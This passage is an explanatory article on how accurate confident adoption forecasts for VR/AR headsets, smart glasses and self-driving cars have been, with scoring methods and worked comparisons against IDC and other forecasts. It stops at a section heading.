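# How accurate confident forecasts of consumer-technology adoption have been

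## What is an adoption forecast, and how can one be scored?

An adoption forecast is a claim about how many people or households will buy or use a product by a given date. Market-research firms sell such forecasts to manufacturers and investors, company heads announce them on stage, and commentators make them too. Since about 2010, people have forecast the adoption of virtual-reality headsets, self-driving cars, smartwatches and connected homes, often with great confidence. Many of the dates have now passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with the outcomes.

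Scoring a forecast takes some care. A claim like "headsets will be mainstream by 2020" doesn't specify what has to happen, to how many people, or how close the outcome must be for the forecast to count as right. The industry also measures adoption in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same product in the same year.

### What the numbers count

Headline figures for gadgets tend to be shipments, which are the units that makers send to shops or buyers in a given period, whether or not anyone ever uses them. International Data Corporation (IDC), a market-research firm, explains in a note to its personal-computer figures, reprinted by the trade site EMSNow, that shipments include those "to distribution channels or end users", so an unsold device in a warehouse counts. In November 2013, press reports said Samsung had sold 800,000 Galaxy Gear smartwatches in two months. A Samsung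 spokesperson confirmed to The Next Web (2013) that the figure meant global shipments, not sales to consumers. The magazine Business Korea had put actual sales below 50,000. That number may have been wrong, but some of the watches were clearly still on shelves. According to ABI Research's *Q1 2014 Wearable Shipments* (2014), retailers and distributors were looking to clear their stock of the first Gear early the next year, and most of the earlier sales had come through bundles with a Samsung phone.

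The installed base is the number of units in use at a given time, and it depends heavily on how long people keep using them. If makers ship 10 million units a year and owners use each one for three years, the installed base settles at about 30 million. With the same shipments, it settles at about 5 million if owners lose interest after six months.

Meta's Quest headsets show the gap between sales and use. UploadVR (2024) compared the nearly 20 million Quests sold by March 2023 with a reported 6.37 million used in October 2022. The second figure is 32 per cent of the first, but the true share in use was probably somewhat higher, because Meta had sold fewer headsets by October. The sales figure came from an internal presentation by Mark Rabkin, Meta's vice-president for VR. Road to VR's *Meta Has Sold Nearly 20 Million Quest Headsets, But Retention Struggles Remain* quotes him telling staff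 in the same talk that the company had to get better at keeping its users.

Other measures are penetration, the share of people or households that own or use a product, and revenue, which can rise because a few enthusiasts spend more. In 2025 several of these measures moved in different directions for the Quest. Shipments fell 42.3 per cent, according to IDC's *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026). Yet Meta told developers in *The State of VR at GDC 2026* (2026) that more people had used a Quest in 2025 than in any earlier year, and that revenue in its app store was "up very slightly". These can all be true if fewer people bought a headset while earlier buyers kept using theirs. Meta gave no user count, though, and it was addressing developers it wanted to keep.

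The choice of category matters as much as the choice of measure. XR, short for extended reality, is the trade's collective name for virtual reality (which replaces the wearer's view), augmented reality (which lays images over it) and mixed reality (which blends the two). Total XR shipments rose 44.4 per cent in the year the Quest slumped, because IDC's total included smart glasses, ordinary-looking glasses with a camera, speakers or an assistant. The figures for 2026 vary just as widely:

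| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Smart eyewear | April–June 2026 | up 35.3% |
| IDC | AR/VR headsets, including XR glasses | April–June 2026 | up 5.1% |
| IDC | Mixed reality headsets only | April–June 2026 | down 22.3% |
| IDC | Virtual reality headsets only | April–June 2026 | down 37.6% |
| Omdia | XR headwear | January–June 2026 | down 38.7% |

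The eyewear figure comes from TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026), the other IDC figures from IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* (2026), and the last row from Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump* (2026). Omdia, a rival research firm, counts AI glasses separately from XR headwear, as Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026) explains. Because the categories vary, someone who predicted a boom in headsets ten years ago could point to the top row today and claim, even in good faith, to have been right, even though the boom is in a different product.

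"Mainstream" is the vaguest term of all. It should mean that a large share of the population uses the product, with the share stated. IDC's *From Gaming to Gaining* (2025) announced, without giving a threshold, that headsets and smart glasses "Go Mainstream" in a year when the firm expected makers to ship 14.3 million of them worldwide, or about one for every 570 people. Yet in a spring 2025 survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler, reported by TechSpot, about 31 per cent of American teenagers said they owned a VR device. If the threshold is ownership by a quarter of the population, VR was mainstream among American teenagers but far from it worldwide.

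### The S-shaped path

Diffusion is the spread of a product through a population over time. When a product succeeds, the curve of its penetration is usually shaped roughly like a stretched S. The curve is almost flat for the first years, because the product is expensive and few people know anyone who has one. It steepens at take-off, the point at which slow early sales turn into rapid growth. Later it flattens again, because most people who want the product already own it.

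Adoption is hard to forecast early on because the flat start of a future success looks much like the flat line of a product that never takes off, and a few years of sales may not be enough to distinguish them. Yearly shipments can also mislead forecasters near the top of the curve. As new buyers run out, shipments can fall while penetration is still rising slowly.

### Forecasts, targets, scenarios and hopes

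A forecast is an attempt to predict the future as accurately as possible from the information available, while a goal, or target, is what somebody would like to happen. In *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos complain that businesses often confuse forecasting with planning and with goals, which are "three different things". When a chief executive says "we will sell ten million next year", it can be hard to tell whether that is a forecast or a goal. One can still check whether the company hit the number, but a miss doesn't show that anyone inside misjudged the market, because the executive may have picked the number to push the sales staff. If the executive says that an event *will* happen by a date, and doesn't call it an aim, it is fair to score the statement as a forecast while remembering who made it.

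A scenario describes what would follow from a set of assumptions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) builds its yearly World Energy Outlook from scenarios. The 2025 edition has three main ones, "none of which are forecasts", according to IEA's *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* (2025). All three start from the same data, and the agency says in IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) that it aims to offer several views of the future instead of one. Scenarios can be useful without coming true. The National Academies make a similar point about forecasts, arguing that accuracy is desirable but not necessary for success. A scenario is wrong only if its assumptions hold and the result doesn't follow. Quoting only the highest scenario is misleading because it suggests that its makers expected that outcome.

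The last kind of statement is a hope with no firm date. In a talk to developers, Meta said it expected "more Mainstream Adults" to enter VR "over the next couple of years". That gives a rough date but no number, so one extra adult would satisfy it. Old forecasts are often this vague. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, an inquiry by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, cites a 1964 prediction of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes that true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

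One remedy is to define vague words before looking at outcomes. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, an audit that Open Philanthropy commissioned, took "soon" to mean one to five years and "most" to mean more than half. Mullins did not count claims that something "may" or "could" happen as forecasts, but treated "likely" as a prediction that it would. Mullins also distinguished whether a technology existed from whether people had widely adopted it. For example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not.

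However, a lexicon cannot supply a missing probability. Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done badly if they were 90 per cent confident in each forecast, but well if they were 50 per cent confident. Most forecasters give no probability, so we can only measure how far off they were.

### Measuring the miss

Suppose an analyst said in 2015 that makers would ship 30 million headsets in 2020, and they shipped 10 million. The overshoot ratio is the forecast quantity divided by the actual quantity, here 30/10 = 3. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. Had makers shipped 60 million, the ratio would be 0.5. An ordinary average of these ratios can mislead. If one forecast is three times too high and another is three times too low, their ratios are 3 and 0.33, and the average of about 1.67 wrongly suggests a lean towards optimism. Multiplying the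 two ratios and taking the square root gives 1, which correctly shows no lean.

Forecasts of dates need other measures. Suppose someone said in 2010 that half of all households would own a robot vacuum cleaner by 2015, and it happened in 2018. The signed timing error is the actual date minus the forecast date, or +3 years in this case. If it had happened in 2014, the error would have been −1 year. The delay factor is the time the event took divided by the time the forecast allowed, both counted from the day of the forecast. Here it is 8 years divided by 5 years, or 1.6. Both measures are useful because a three-year delay matters much less on a thirty-year forecast (a delay factor of 1.1) than on a one-year forecast (a delay factor of 4).

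Because adoption follows an S-shaped path, a fairly small error in timing can produce a large overshoot ratio during take-off. If sales are doubling every year, a forecast that is right except for starting one year early will have an overshoot ratio of 2. Near the top of the curve, the same one-year error might change the ratio by only a few hundredths.

If a predicted event still hasn't happened, we can only put lower bounds on its delay factor and timing error. Suppose a claim made in 2016 for 2020 is still unfulfilled in 2026. Ten years have passed and the forecast allowed four, so the delay factor is at least 10/4 = 2.5. The timing error is at least six years. Both bounds rise until the event happens.

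Leaving out such cases makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. The timing errors in Mullins cover only events that took place, since an event without a date has no error to compute. Suppose four events were all forecast for 2015, and three happened in 2014, 2015 and 2016, while the fourth still hasn't happened in 2026. The average error of the first three is zero, but including the fourth at its minimum of eleven years raises the average to at least 2.75 years. The median is 0.5 years however late the fourth is, so it is often the safer measure. Lower bounds also need careful handling, because a recent claim cannot have a large one yet. A promise made in 2022 for 2025 and still unfulfilled in 2026 has taken at least 4/3, or about 1.3, times as long as forecast, and that ratio may be low only because little time has passed.

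### The 30 per cent rule

Some audits score forecasts simply as right or wrong. Mullins counts a forecast as right if the event happens within 30 per cent of the forecast period either side of the forecast date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 covers ten years, so it is right if the event happens from 1997 to 2003. This means the delay factor must be between 0.7 and 1.3. Many unfulfilled forecasts can already be scored under this rule. The 2016 claim for 2020, for example, is wrong even if the event happens later, because its window closed early in 2021.

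Mullins acknowledges that the 30 per cent window is a judgement call and tests other widths. Mullins calculated that a random guess would pass 8 per cent of the time with a 10 per cent window, 21 per cent with a 30 per cent window and 33 per cent with a 50 per cent window. Open Philanthropy found the comparison with random guessing unconvincing, both here and in an earlier audit by the same team, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It does seem a low bar, because the calculation treats the event as equally likely in any of 59 years, and almost anyone who follows a technology could narrow that range.

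The rule also, oddly, counts early arrival as a failure. If somebody says in 1990 that a product will be in most homes "by 2000" and it gets there in 1995, the forecast fails under the rule, though most people would say the forecaster was right. When a forecast says "by" a certain date, a delay factor below 1 is better read as a success.

### Writing a prediction down

With those measures, we can record predictions in a common form with six entries, shown below for an invented case and a real one.

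| Entry | Invented claim | Real forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Head of an appliance company | IDC |
| When made | 2016 | September 2025 |
| What exactly | A tenth of US households will own a laundry-folding machine | Shipments of AR/VR headsets and display-less smart glasses will grow 39.2% in 2025 |
| Due date | 2020 | End of 2025 |
| Outcome | Not reached by 2026 | Growth of 44.4%, as Ubrani and Llamas reported |
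| Score | Delay factor at least 2.5 | Overshoot ratio about 0.96 |

The real score assumes that IDC counted the same devices both times and did not revise its 2024 total. The result is excellent, but IDC made the forecast more than eight months into the year. Firms like IDC regularly reissue their forecasts, and each edition, or vintage, should have its own entry. Otherwise a late, easy forecast can be counted in place of an early one that missed badly.

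The reliability of a table of this kind depends on which forecasts go into it. Open Philanthropy observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on anecdote, with supporters listing predictions that look brilliant in hindsight and sceptics listing failures. With consumer gadgets, the failures are easier to remember, because a famous executive being wrong by a decade makes a better story than an analyst being right to within 5 per cent. If 100 out of 1,000 forecasts failed badly, and the public remembers 20 of the failures and two of the successes, then 91 per cent of the remembered forecasts are failures, although the true rate is 10 per cent. Judging how far to trust a new claim therefore requires a reference class, a set of similar past cases that somebody gathered without first checking how they turned out. Mullins went some way towards this by taking as many forecasts as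 possible from each document, including the dull ones.

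## How far off were the forecasts for VR and AR headsets?

IDC has published headset forecasts several times a year since 2016, so its record is a fairer test than a few memorable quotations. Between 2016 and 2020, it repeatedly forecast a boom four or five years away, and those forecasts were roughly 6 to 19 times too high.

### The boom that kept moving

In April 2016, when the first Oculus Rift and HTC Vive headsets were just reaching buyers, IDC (2016) forecast that makers would ship 64.8 million VR and 45.6 million AR headsets in 2020, or 110.4 million in all. By December, IDC had lowered the total to 76.0 million (*Augmented and virtual reality headsets expected to grow*, 2016). It barely changed the VR forecast but cut the AR forecast by two-thirds.

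IDC's *Worldwide Augmented and Virtual Reality Headset Market to Hit 99.4 Million Units* (March 2017) forecast that shipments would reach that level in 2021. By October the firm had cut the figure to 81.2 million, according to Digital TV Europe's *IDC*. Tom Mainelli, an IDC vice-president, said at the time that VR had suffered from "some unrealistic growth expectations". IDC's March forecast was one of these, and the new one still required shipments to grow sixfold in four years.

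After that, IDC kept forecasting about the same number of headsets, but for later years. Its *Demand for augmented reality/virtual reality headsets expected to rebound in 2018* (March 2018) forecast 68.9 million for 2022. Three months later IDC lowered that to 65.9 million, as M+E Connections' *IDC* (2018) reported. IDC's *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality Headsets Poised for Significant Growth* (2019) forecast 68.6 million for 2023, and its *AR and VR Headsets Will See Shipments Decline in the Near Term* (March 2020) forecast 76.7 million for 2024.

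Actual shipments fell far short of this. IDC often publishes a growth rate without the previous year's total, so the approximate totals here are calculated from growth rates. IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* gives 11.2 million headsets for 2021, up 92.1 per cent, which implies about 5.8 million in 2020. The 2021 total is still the record, as IDC (2025) confirms. Shipments fell to 8.8 million in 2022, according to IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023), and by another 23.5 per cent in 2023 (IDC, 2024), to about 6.7 million. They rose 10 per cent in 2024, to about 7.4 million.

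| Edition | Year forecast | Forecast (millions) | Actual (millions) | Overshoot ratio | Ratio for a no-growth guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 2020 | 110.4 | 5.8 | 19 | 0.33 |
| December 2016 | 2020 | 76.0 | 5.8 | 13 | 0.33 |
| March 2017 | 2021 | 99.4 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 0.90 |
| October 2017 | 2021 | 81.2 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 0.90 |
| March 2018 | 2022 | 68.9 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 0.95 |
| June 2018 | 2022 | 65.9 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 0.95 |
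| March 2019 | 2023 | 68.6 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 0.88 |
| March 2020 | 2024 | 76.7 | 7.4 | 10.4 | 0.77 |

IDC's earlier and later totals cover roughly the same products, so they can be compared. They have always excluded cardboard phone holders and smart glasses without displays. IDC has since separated mixed reality from VR, and it has separated from AR the glasses that plug into a phone or computer and show the wearer a large screen. IDC calls those glasses "extended reality", but "display glasses" is a clearer name. IDC's *Worldwide Augmented, Extended, Mixed, and Virtual Reality Headset Forecast Update, 2024–2028* describes both new categories as former subcategories of VR and AR, so separating them did not substantially change what the totals cover.

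The geometric mean of the eight overshoot ratios, which treats high and low misses alike, is 10. The ratios aren't independent tests, because they come from one firm and cover five consecutive years. IDC was also lucky with the forecasts it published in 2017, because their target year was the market's best ever. If it had made its 99.4 million forecast for 2022 instead, the ratio would have been 11.

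The last column of the table gives the ratio for a simple benchmark, which assumes that shipments would stay at the level of the last full year. From 2017 on, the benchmark was always within a quarter of the outcome. It did worse in 2016, when the market had barely begun. IDC's growth rates imply that about 1.9 million headsets shipped in 2015, a third of the 2020 total, so the benchmark was three times too low, though still much closer than the forecasts that were 13 or 19 times too high.

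The totals stayed flat, but the mix of products changed. In 2016 the bestselling devices were screenless viewers such as Samsung's Gear VR, which hold a phone in front of the eyes as a display. For much of 2017 phone makers gave these viewers away with expensive phones, according to M+E Connections. When most of them stopped, few people wanted to buy a viewer separately. IDC had therefore projected tenfold growth from a base that included many cheap accessories.

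The market looks healthier if the viewers are left out. IDC's *AR Headset Prevalence is Still a Few Years Out* (2018) covers only tethered headsets, which plug into a computer or console, and standalone headsets, which need neither. The growth rate it gives implies that about 3.2 million of these shipped in 2017. By 2025, when the viewers had almost disappeared, total shipments were roughly 5.5 million, so shipments of the other headsets had grown by about 70 per cent in eight years. That is decent growth, but the same paper forecast 53.1 million for 2022, which was at least six times too high.

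Much of the overestimate came from AR. In 2019 IDC forecast 36.7 million VR and 31.9 million AR headsets for 2023. Judging by IDC's *AR/VR Headset Market Forecast to Decline 8.3% in 2023* (2023), the AR total that year was about 455,000, so the AR forecast was about 70 times too high, compared with about six times for VR. VR headsets were already on sale and improving, but the AR forecast depended on devices that companies didn't yet know how to make cheaply. Mainelli had warned in 2016 that these were "dramatically harder to produce than VR products".

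### The rebound that is always next year

IDC's short-range forecasts were much more accurate, though they also tended to be too high. In eight of the years from 2016 to 2025, the firm published a spring forecast for the year already under way. The first was almost exactly right, at 10.0 million headsets against an actual 10.1 million. The other seven were too high, and the geometric mean of all eight ratios of forecast to actual is about 1.4.

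IDC revises its shipment data, so the outcomes in these tables can shift a little. On 20 December 2023, it estimated that year's shipments at 8.1 million, but three months later its figures implied 6.7 million. Such revisions are never large enough to account for a forecast that was ten times too high.

The growth forecasts make the lean easier to see:

| Year | Growth IDC forecast | When | What happened |
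|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +48.5% | March 2018 | about −30% |
| 2019 | +54.1% | March 2019 | about −3% |
| 2020 | +23.6% | March 2020 | about +2% |
| 2021 | +46.2% (VR only) | September 2020 | +92.1% (all headsets) |
| 2022 | +46.9% | March 2022 | −20.9% |
| 2023 | +14% | March 2023 | −23.5% |
| 2024 | +46.4% | December 2023 | +10% |
| 2025 | +41.4% | September 2024 | roughly −25% |
| 2026 | +87% | March 2025 | +9.5% expected |
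| 2027 | +78.6% | with data for April–June 2026 | not yet known |

The outcome for 2018 is the total of 5.9 million in Mott's *VR Headset Sales for 2019 Are Already Impressive*. The forecasts for 2021, 2023 and 2025 come from IDC's VR release of September 2020, IDC's *Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023* (2023) and IDC's *Mixed and Extended Reality Headsets to Drive Strong Growth Through 2028* (2024).

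IDC forecast growth for every year in the table, usually by pointing to a product about to go on sale. The only real boom came in 2021, which was also the only year the market beat the forecast. Meta's Quest 2 made up 78 per cent of shipments that year, when many people were stuck at home with money to spend. IDC had recently forecast several booms that didn't come, but by the middle of 2021 it was more cautious. In *Facebook Leads the VR Headset Market in Q1 2021* (2021), it forecast VR growth of just 28.9 per cent, citing component shortages.

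Research firms disagree about whether the market made a modest recovery in 2024. IDC reported a 10 per cent rise in shipments of VR and AR headsets combined, but Counterpoint Research (2025), a rival firm, found that VR shipments fell 12 per cent, their third yearly decline in a row. AR was too small to explain the whole difference.

IDC also underestimated shipments of Apple's Vision Pro, a headset now often remembered as a flop. In December 2023 it expected Apple to ship fewer than 200,000 the following year, but Apple's 5.2 per cent share of the 2024 market works out at about 385,000.

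IDC has lowered its forecast for a 2026 rebound in stages. In March 2025 it forecast that shipments would grow 87 per cent in 2026, which implied about 12 million headsets and would have passed the 2021 peak. It repeated the forecast that June in *AR/VR Market Rebounds with 18.1% Growth in Latest Quarter* (2025). In February 2026 it still expected shipments of mixed reality headsets to rise from just under 4 million to 6 million that year, according to *With attention shifting to AI smart glasses, VR faces another reality check* (2026). In April Meta raised the price of its Quest headsets to cover the higher cost of memory chips. IDC now expects mixed reality shipments to fall 27.2 per cent in 2026, and the whole category to grow just 9.5 per cent, because of display glasses.

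IDC now forecasts the big jump in shipments for 2027. Even if it comes, total shipments would be just under 11 million, slightly below the 2021 peak that IDC had expected the market to pass a year earlier. The two editions of the forecast are comparable because both cover augmented, extended, mixed and virtual reality.

Omdia expects no such jump. It forecasts 6.2 million units of XR headwear in 2026, down 12 per cent, and 6.5 million in 2027, up 4.8 per cent, according to Advanced Television. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Both firms group display glasses with headsets and count glasses like the original Ray-Ban Metas separately, but they seem to differ on which glasses belong with headsets. IDC's figures include 1.3 million display glasses in 2025 and more than double that in 2026, while Omdia expects about a million in 2026.

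IDC and Omdia also disagree about headsets. IDC expects mixed reality shipments to grow 34.7 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030. Omdia expects the standalone headset market to shrink again in 2027 and to recover in 2028 only if Apple releases a cheaper Vision Pro. Given IDC's record of forecasting next-year rebounds, Omdia's forecast seems safer.

### Jesse Schell's 40 predictions

Jesse Schell, who runs a game studio and teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, made 40 predictions about VR and AR in late 2015, most of them with target dates. He revised some for a developers' conference the following March. UploadVR's *Jesse Schell's 40 predictions for VR by 2025* lists the first version, in which gamers would buy eight million headsets in 2016. Pocket Gamer's *GDC 2016* gives the revised version, which moved the deadline to the end of 2017.

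The list covers technology and culture as well as sales, so we can compare how one forecaster did on each. The outcomes below come mainly from *Ten Years of Virtual Reality*, a look back by the German technology publisher heise, but some of the verdicts are stricter than heise's.

| Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| VR headsets will be on the consumer market permanently from 2016 | Still on sale | Right so far |
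| By 2022 most VR revenue will come from self-contained portable headsets | Happened by 2020 | Right |
| A major new kind of game made for VR will appear by the end of 2018 | Beat Saber came out in 2018 and founded a genre of fitness games | Right |
| Foveated rendering (drawing sharply only where the eye is looking) will exist by 2020 and be useful by 2025 | In a mass-market headset by 2023 | Right |
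| By 2025 "video AR", which films the surroundings and shows them on a screen, will dominate AR | The dominant form of portable AR | Right |
| There will be at least 20 VR roller coasters by 2020 | 24 existed in March 2016 | Already true |
| There will be no more corded VR headsets by 2025 | A small minority remain | Wrong as worded |
| Eight million gamer headsets will sell by the end of 2017 | Sales fell far short | Wrong |
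| Headset sales will double each year until saturation | Shipments fell in 2017 | Wrong |
| News stories about VR addiction will be frequent by the end of 2017 | Never became frequent | Wrong |
| VR home movies will be our most treasured possessions by 2025 | Only enthusiasts make them | Wrong |
| AR lectures will be popular by 2025 | Still science fiction | Wrong |

Schell was good at predicting which kind of headset would win, but not how many people would buy one. The worst mistake was the prediction of annual doubling. Starting from 10.1 million headsets in 2016, it implies 162 million in 2020, which is 28 times the actual number and a larger error than IDC's first forecast. According to heise, Schell expected sales of portable headsets to reach a billion by 2022, mostly of cheap phone holders, which their makers abandoned in 2019.

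Two other entries on the list are harder to score. Schell said Microsoft would announce a headset for its Xbox console as soon as Sony had sold ten million of its own. Sony sold about five million of its first model and has published no figures for the second, so the condition was probably never met and the prediction is neither right nor wrong. He also expected four mobile headsets for every gamer headset "in general", but gave no date. IDC's forecast for 2016 implied about that ratio, but by 2018 viewers made up 29.3 per cent of VR shipments.

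Schell had misjudged VR before, when he expected it to be mainstream by around 2005, according to UploadVR's *30th Time's The Charm*, which doesn't define what he counted as mainstream. Before a talk about VR and AR in 2025, described in Takahashi's *Jesse Schell*, he had become very sceptical of claims that VR would grow fast.

### A billion users and an $80 billion market

In his best-known statement about VR, Mark Zuckerberg said in 2017 that he wanted a billion people to use Oculus headsets. Fortune noted that he didn't say by when, so the goal can't be scored as a forecast. The 6.37 million Quests reportedly in use in October 2022 were about 0.6 per cent of a billion.

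The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast the size of the market in dollars rather than in headsets. Its 2016 report had three scenarios for 2025. The highest, $182 billion, assumed that headsets would become a general-purpose computing platform, according to UploadVR's *Nearly 6 Million Wired VR Headsets Could Ship in 2016, Analyst Says*. The lowest was $23 billion. Scoring the $182 billion as a prediction would be unfair, since its main assumption didn't come true. But the analyst Heather Bellini did make a forecast in Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), where she said she expected an $80 billion market by 2025.

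The $80 billion forecast was too high, even on a generous count. In September 2025, IDC expected spending on apps, services and related technologies to reach nearly $12 billion that year. Makers shipped about 14.5 million headsets and smart glasses in 2025. To bring in the other $68 billion, those devices would have had to sell for an average of about $4,700 each, more than even Apple's Vision Pro, which costs $3,499. Reaching the lowest scenario would have taken an average of about $760 per device, probably more than buyers paid, since most of the devices were fairly cheap smart glasses. If so, the market fell short of all three scenarios, and the forecast was at least 3.5 times too high.

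The metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds, brought another round of enthusiasm during the pandemic. In March 2022, Mainelli said that IDC didn't expect "this frothy behavior" to affect headset volumes soon, but in the same release IDC forecast more than 50 million headsets for 2026. The firm's latest growth rate implies about 6 million, which would give that forecast an overshoot ratio of around 8. Meta has since closed Horizon Workrooms, its virtual office, and J.P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has declared "another VR winter".

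### Do smart glasses vindicate the old forecasts?

Smart glasses shipments rose sharply in 2025 while headset shipments fell. In December, *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025) forecast that shipments of mixed and virtual reality headsets would fall 42.8 per cent that year and that the rest of the XR market would grow 211.2 per cent. That amounted to 3.9 million headsets and 10.6 million glasses, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reality Labs Cuts Add to Fears of 'VR Winter'*. About nine million of the glasses had no display. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, said it sold seven million in 2025.

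Growth continued into 2026, with makers shipping about 2.25 million display-less glasses in the first three months, compared with 2.7 million in all of 2024, according to *Smart Glasses Surge* (Ubrani, 2026). Display glasses are also growing, from a smaller base. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker* (2026) reports that shipments of what it calls AR smart glasses rose 108 per cent in 2025. A year earlier, the firm had expected yearly growth of "over 30%", which was consistent with the outcome but less than a third of the actual rate.

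The old forecasts were far too high even if smart glasses are counted. IDC had forecast 76.7 million headsets for 2024. Headsets and display-less glasses together came to about 10.1 million that year, so the forecast was 7.6 times the actual figure, compared with 10.4 times for headsets alone. In September 2025, IDC expected headsets and glasses together to reach 43.1 million in 2029, well under the 76.0 million headsets it had once forecast for 2020.

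The glasses also differ from the headsets IDC had in mind when it forecast an AR boom in 2017. It expected AR headsets to bring in $48.7 billion in 2021, with most costing well over $1,000. Its examples of their use included a worker viewing a building plan or the organs of a human body. Most smart glasses sold today have no display, so they are closer to earphones with a camera than to AR headsets.

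Display glasses are closer to the product that was promised, although for now most people use them as a private screen for games and films. In June 2025, with half the year already gone, IDC forecast that makers would ship 2.2 million that year. They shipped 1.3 million, an overshoot ratio of 1.7. IDC had once forecast 45.6 million AR headsets for 2020, in a category that then included display glasses. Its June 2025 forecasts for AR headsets and display glasses together come to about 9 million in 2029, a fifth of the old forecast and nine years later. AR headsets alone account for 457,000 of that total.

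IDC expects 18.7 million smart glasses without displays to ship in 2029, while phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year. Privacy concerns could slow adoption of the glasses. People have worried about wearable cameras since Google Glass launched more than a decade ago. Those worries have eased somewhat, but Meta's reported plan to add facial recognition to its Ray-Bans could revive them.

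## What became of the dates set for self-driving cars?

Headsets were already on sale when IDC forecast a boom in them. Most people who set dates for self-driving cars were predicting a machine that nobody had yet built, and most of those dates passed without it. But "self-driving" covers several quite different kinds of car, and one forecast that looks absurd today was too low for the kind the forecasters meant.

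### What counts as self-driving

SAE International, an engineers' association, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, a car can steer and control its speed at the same time in some conditions, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The research firm Canalys counts sales of such cars, and one of its vice-presidents says in *Level 2 autonomous driving Q4 2020 and full year 2020* (2021) that "these are not self-driving cars". At level 3, the driver may look away in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, but must take over when the car asks.

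A level 4 car needs nobody to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop, but it works only within limits such as a mapped area. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with no driver in the car, are normally level 4. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, in all conditions. Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* quotes Gill Pratt, head of the Toyota Research Institute, as saying that the industry was "not even close" to level 5, and nobody sells a level 5 car in 2026.

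The levels of driving automation would change people's lives to very different degrees. Level 2 makes a long drive less tiring. A level 4 taxi saves the driver's wages, but only where an operator has prepared it to run. A blind person would need something near level 5 to own a car and go anywhere in it. Product names don't help buyers tell the levels apart. For example, the "Full Self-Driving" software that Tesla sells to car owners is level 2.

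### Ten million cars by 2020

Business Insider's analysts forecast that nearly 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. Courtney (2016) pointed out in *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road* that they counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction". That definition covered systems already on sale from Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti.

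By that definition the forecast was too low. According to Canalys, carmakers sold 11.2 million cars with level 2 features in 2020, 78 per cent more than in 2019. That implies sales of about 17.5 million across 2019 and 2020. Nearly all of those cars would still have been on the road, so the overshoot ratio was below 0.6.

The analysts did worse on full autonomy. They expected cars that could handle every road situation without the driver's help to appear in 2019, and none has yet. They were more careful about cars with nobody at the wheel. Their summary, reprinted in Georgetown Watch's *10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020* (2016), described these as "a long ways off".

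Other people then repeated the number without the definition. The World Economic Forum's *When will there be a self-driving car in your driveway?* (2017) said only that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road. A quiz answer on Ohio State University's web page *How Many Self Driving Cars will be on the Road by 2020?* put all 10 million in the United States. Anyone who saw the figure there would now remember it as a ludicrous failure.

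Business Insider's *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years* had given a far lower estimate, from the research firm Frost & Sullivan, of about 180,000 self-driving cars shipped by 2020. The two figures differ by a factor of 55, probably because the firms were counting different kinds of vehicles.

### The analysts' forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for 2025 tended to be about more capable cars, and they were far too high. Automotive Fleet reported that Juniper Research expected almost 20 million fully autonomous vehicles on the road by then, with adoption taking off in 2021. The next edition of Juniper's forecast raised the figure to about 22 million in consumers' hands, according to CleanTechnica's *Self-Driving Car Production To Hit 14.5 Million A Year By 2025* (2016).

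Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had just over 3,000 cars in December 2025, according to Sherwood News. Even if everyone else combined had ten times as many driverless cars, Juniper's first forecast would still have been about 600 times too high, a far larger error than any in IDC's headset record. Juniper was much closer for 2020, when it expected only a few thousand self-driving cars, but it wrongly predicted rapid growth after that.

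Canalys forecast in 2016 that 15 per cent of new cars sold in 2025 would have level 3 or level 4 automation. The real share was well below 1 per cent, since only a few expensive models offered even level 3. The firm also estimated that 1.3 per cent of cars sold in 2016 would have level 2. By the last three months of 2020, that share had reached 30 per cent in the United States and 12 per cent in China. Car buyers quickly took up automation that was cheap and left the driver in charge, but Canalys overestimated how soon the higher levels would follow.

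One well-known forecast is not due until 2035. In June 2016, IHS Automotive predicted that the world would have nearly 21 million self-driving cars by then, as Fortune (2016) reported. If IHS meant cars that need no driver, and as many as 20,000 of those exist today, the number would have to double about every 11 months to meet the forecast.

### What the companies promised

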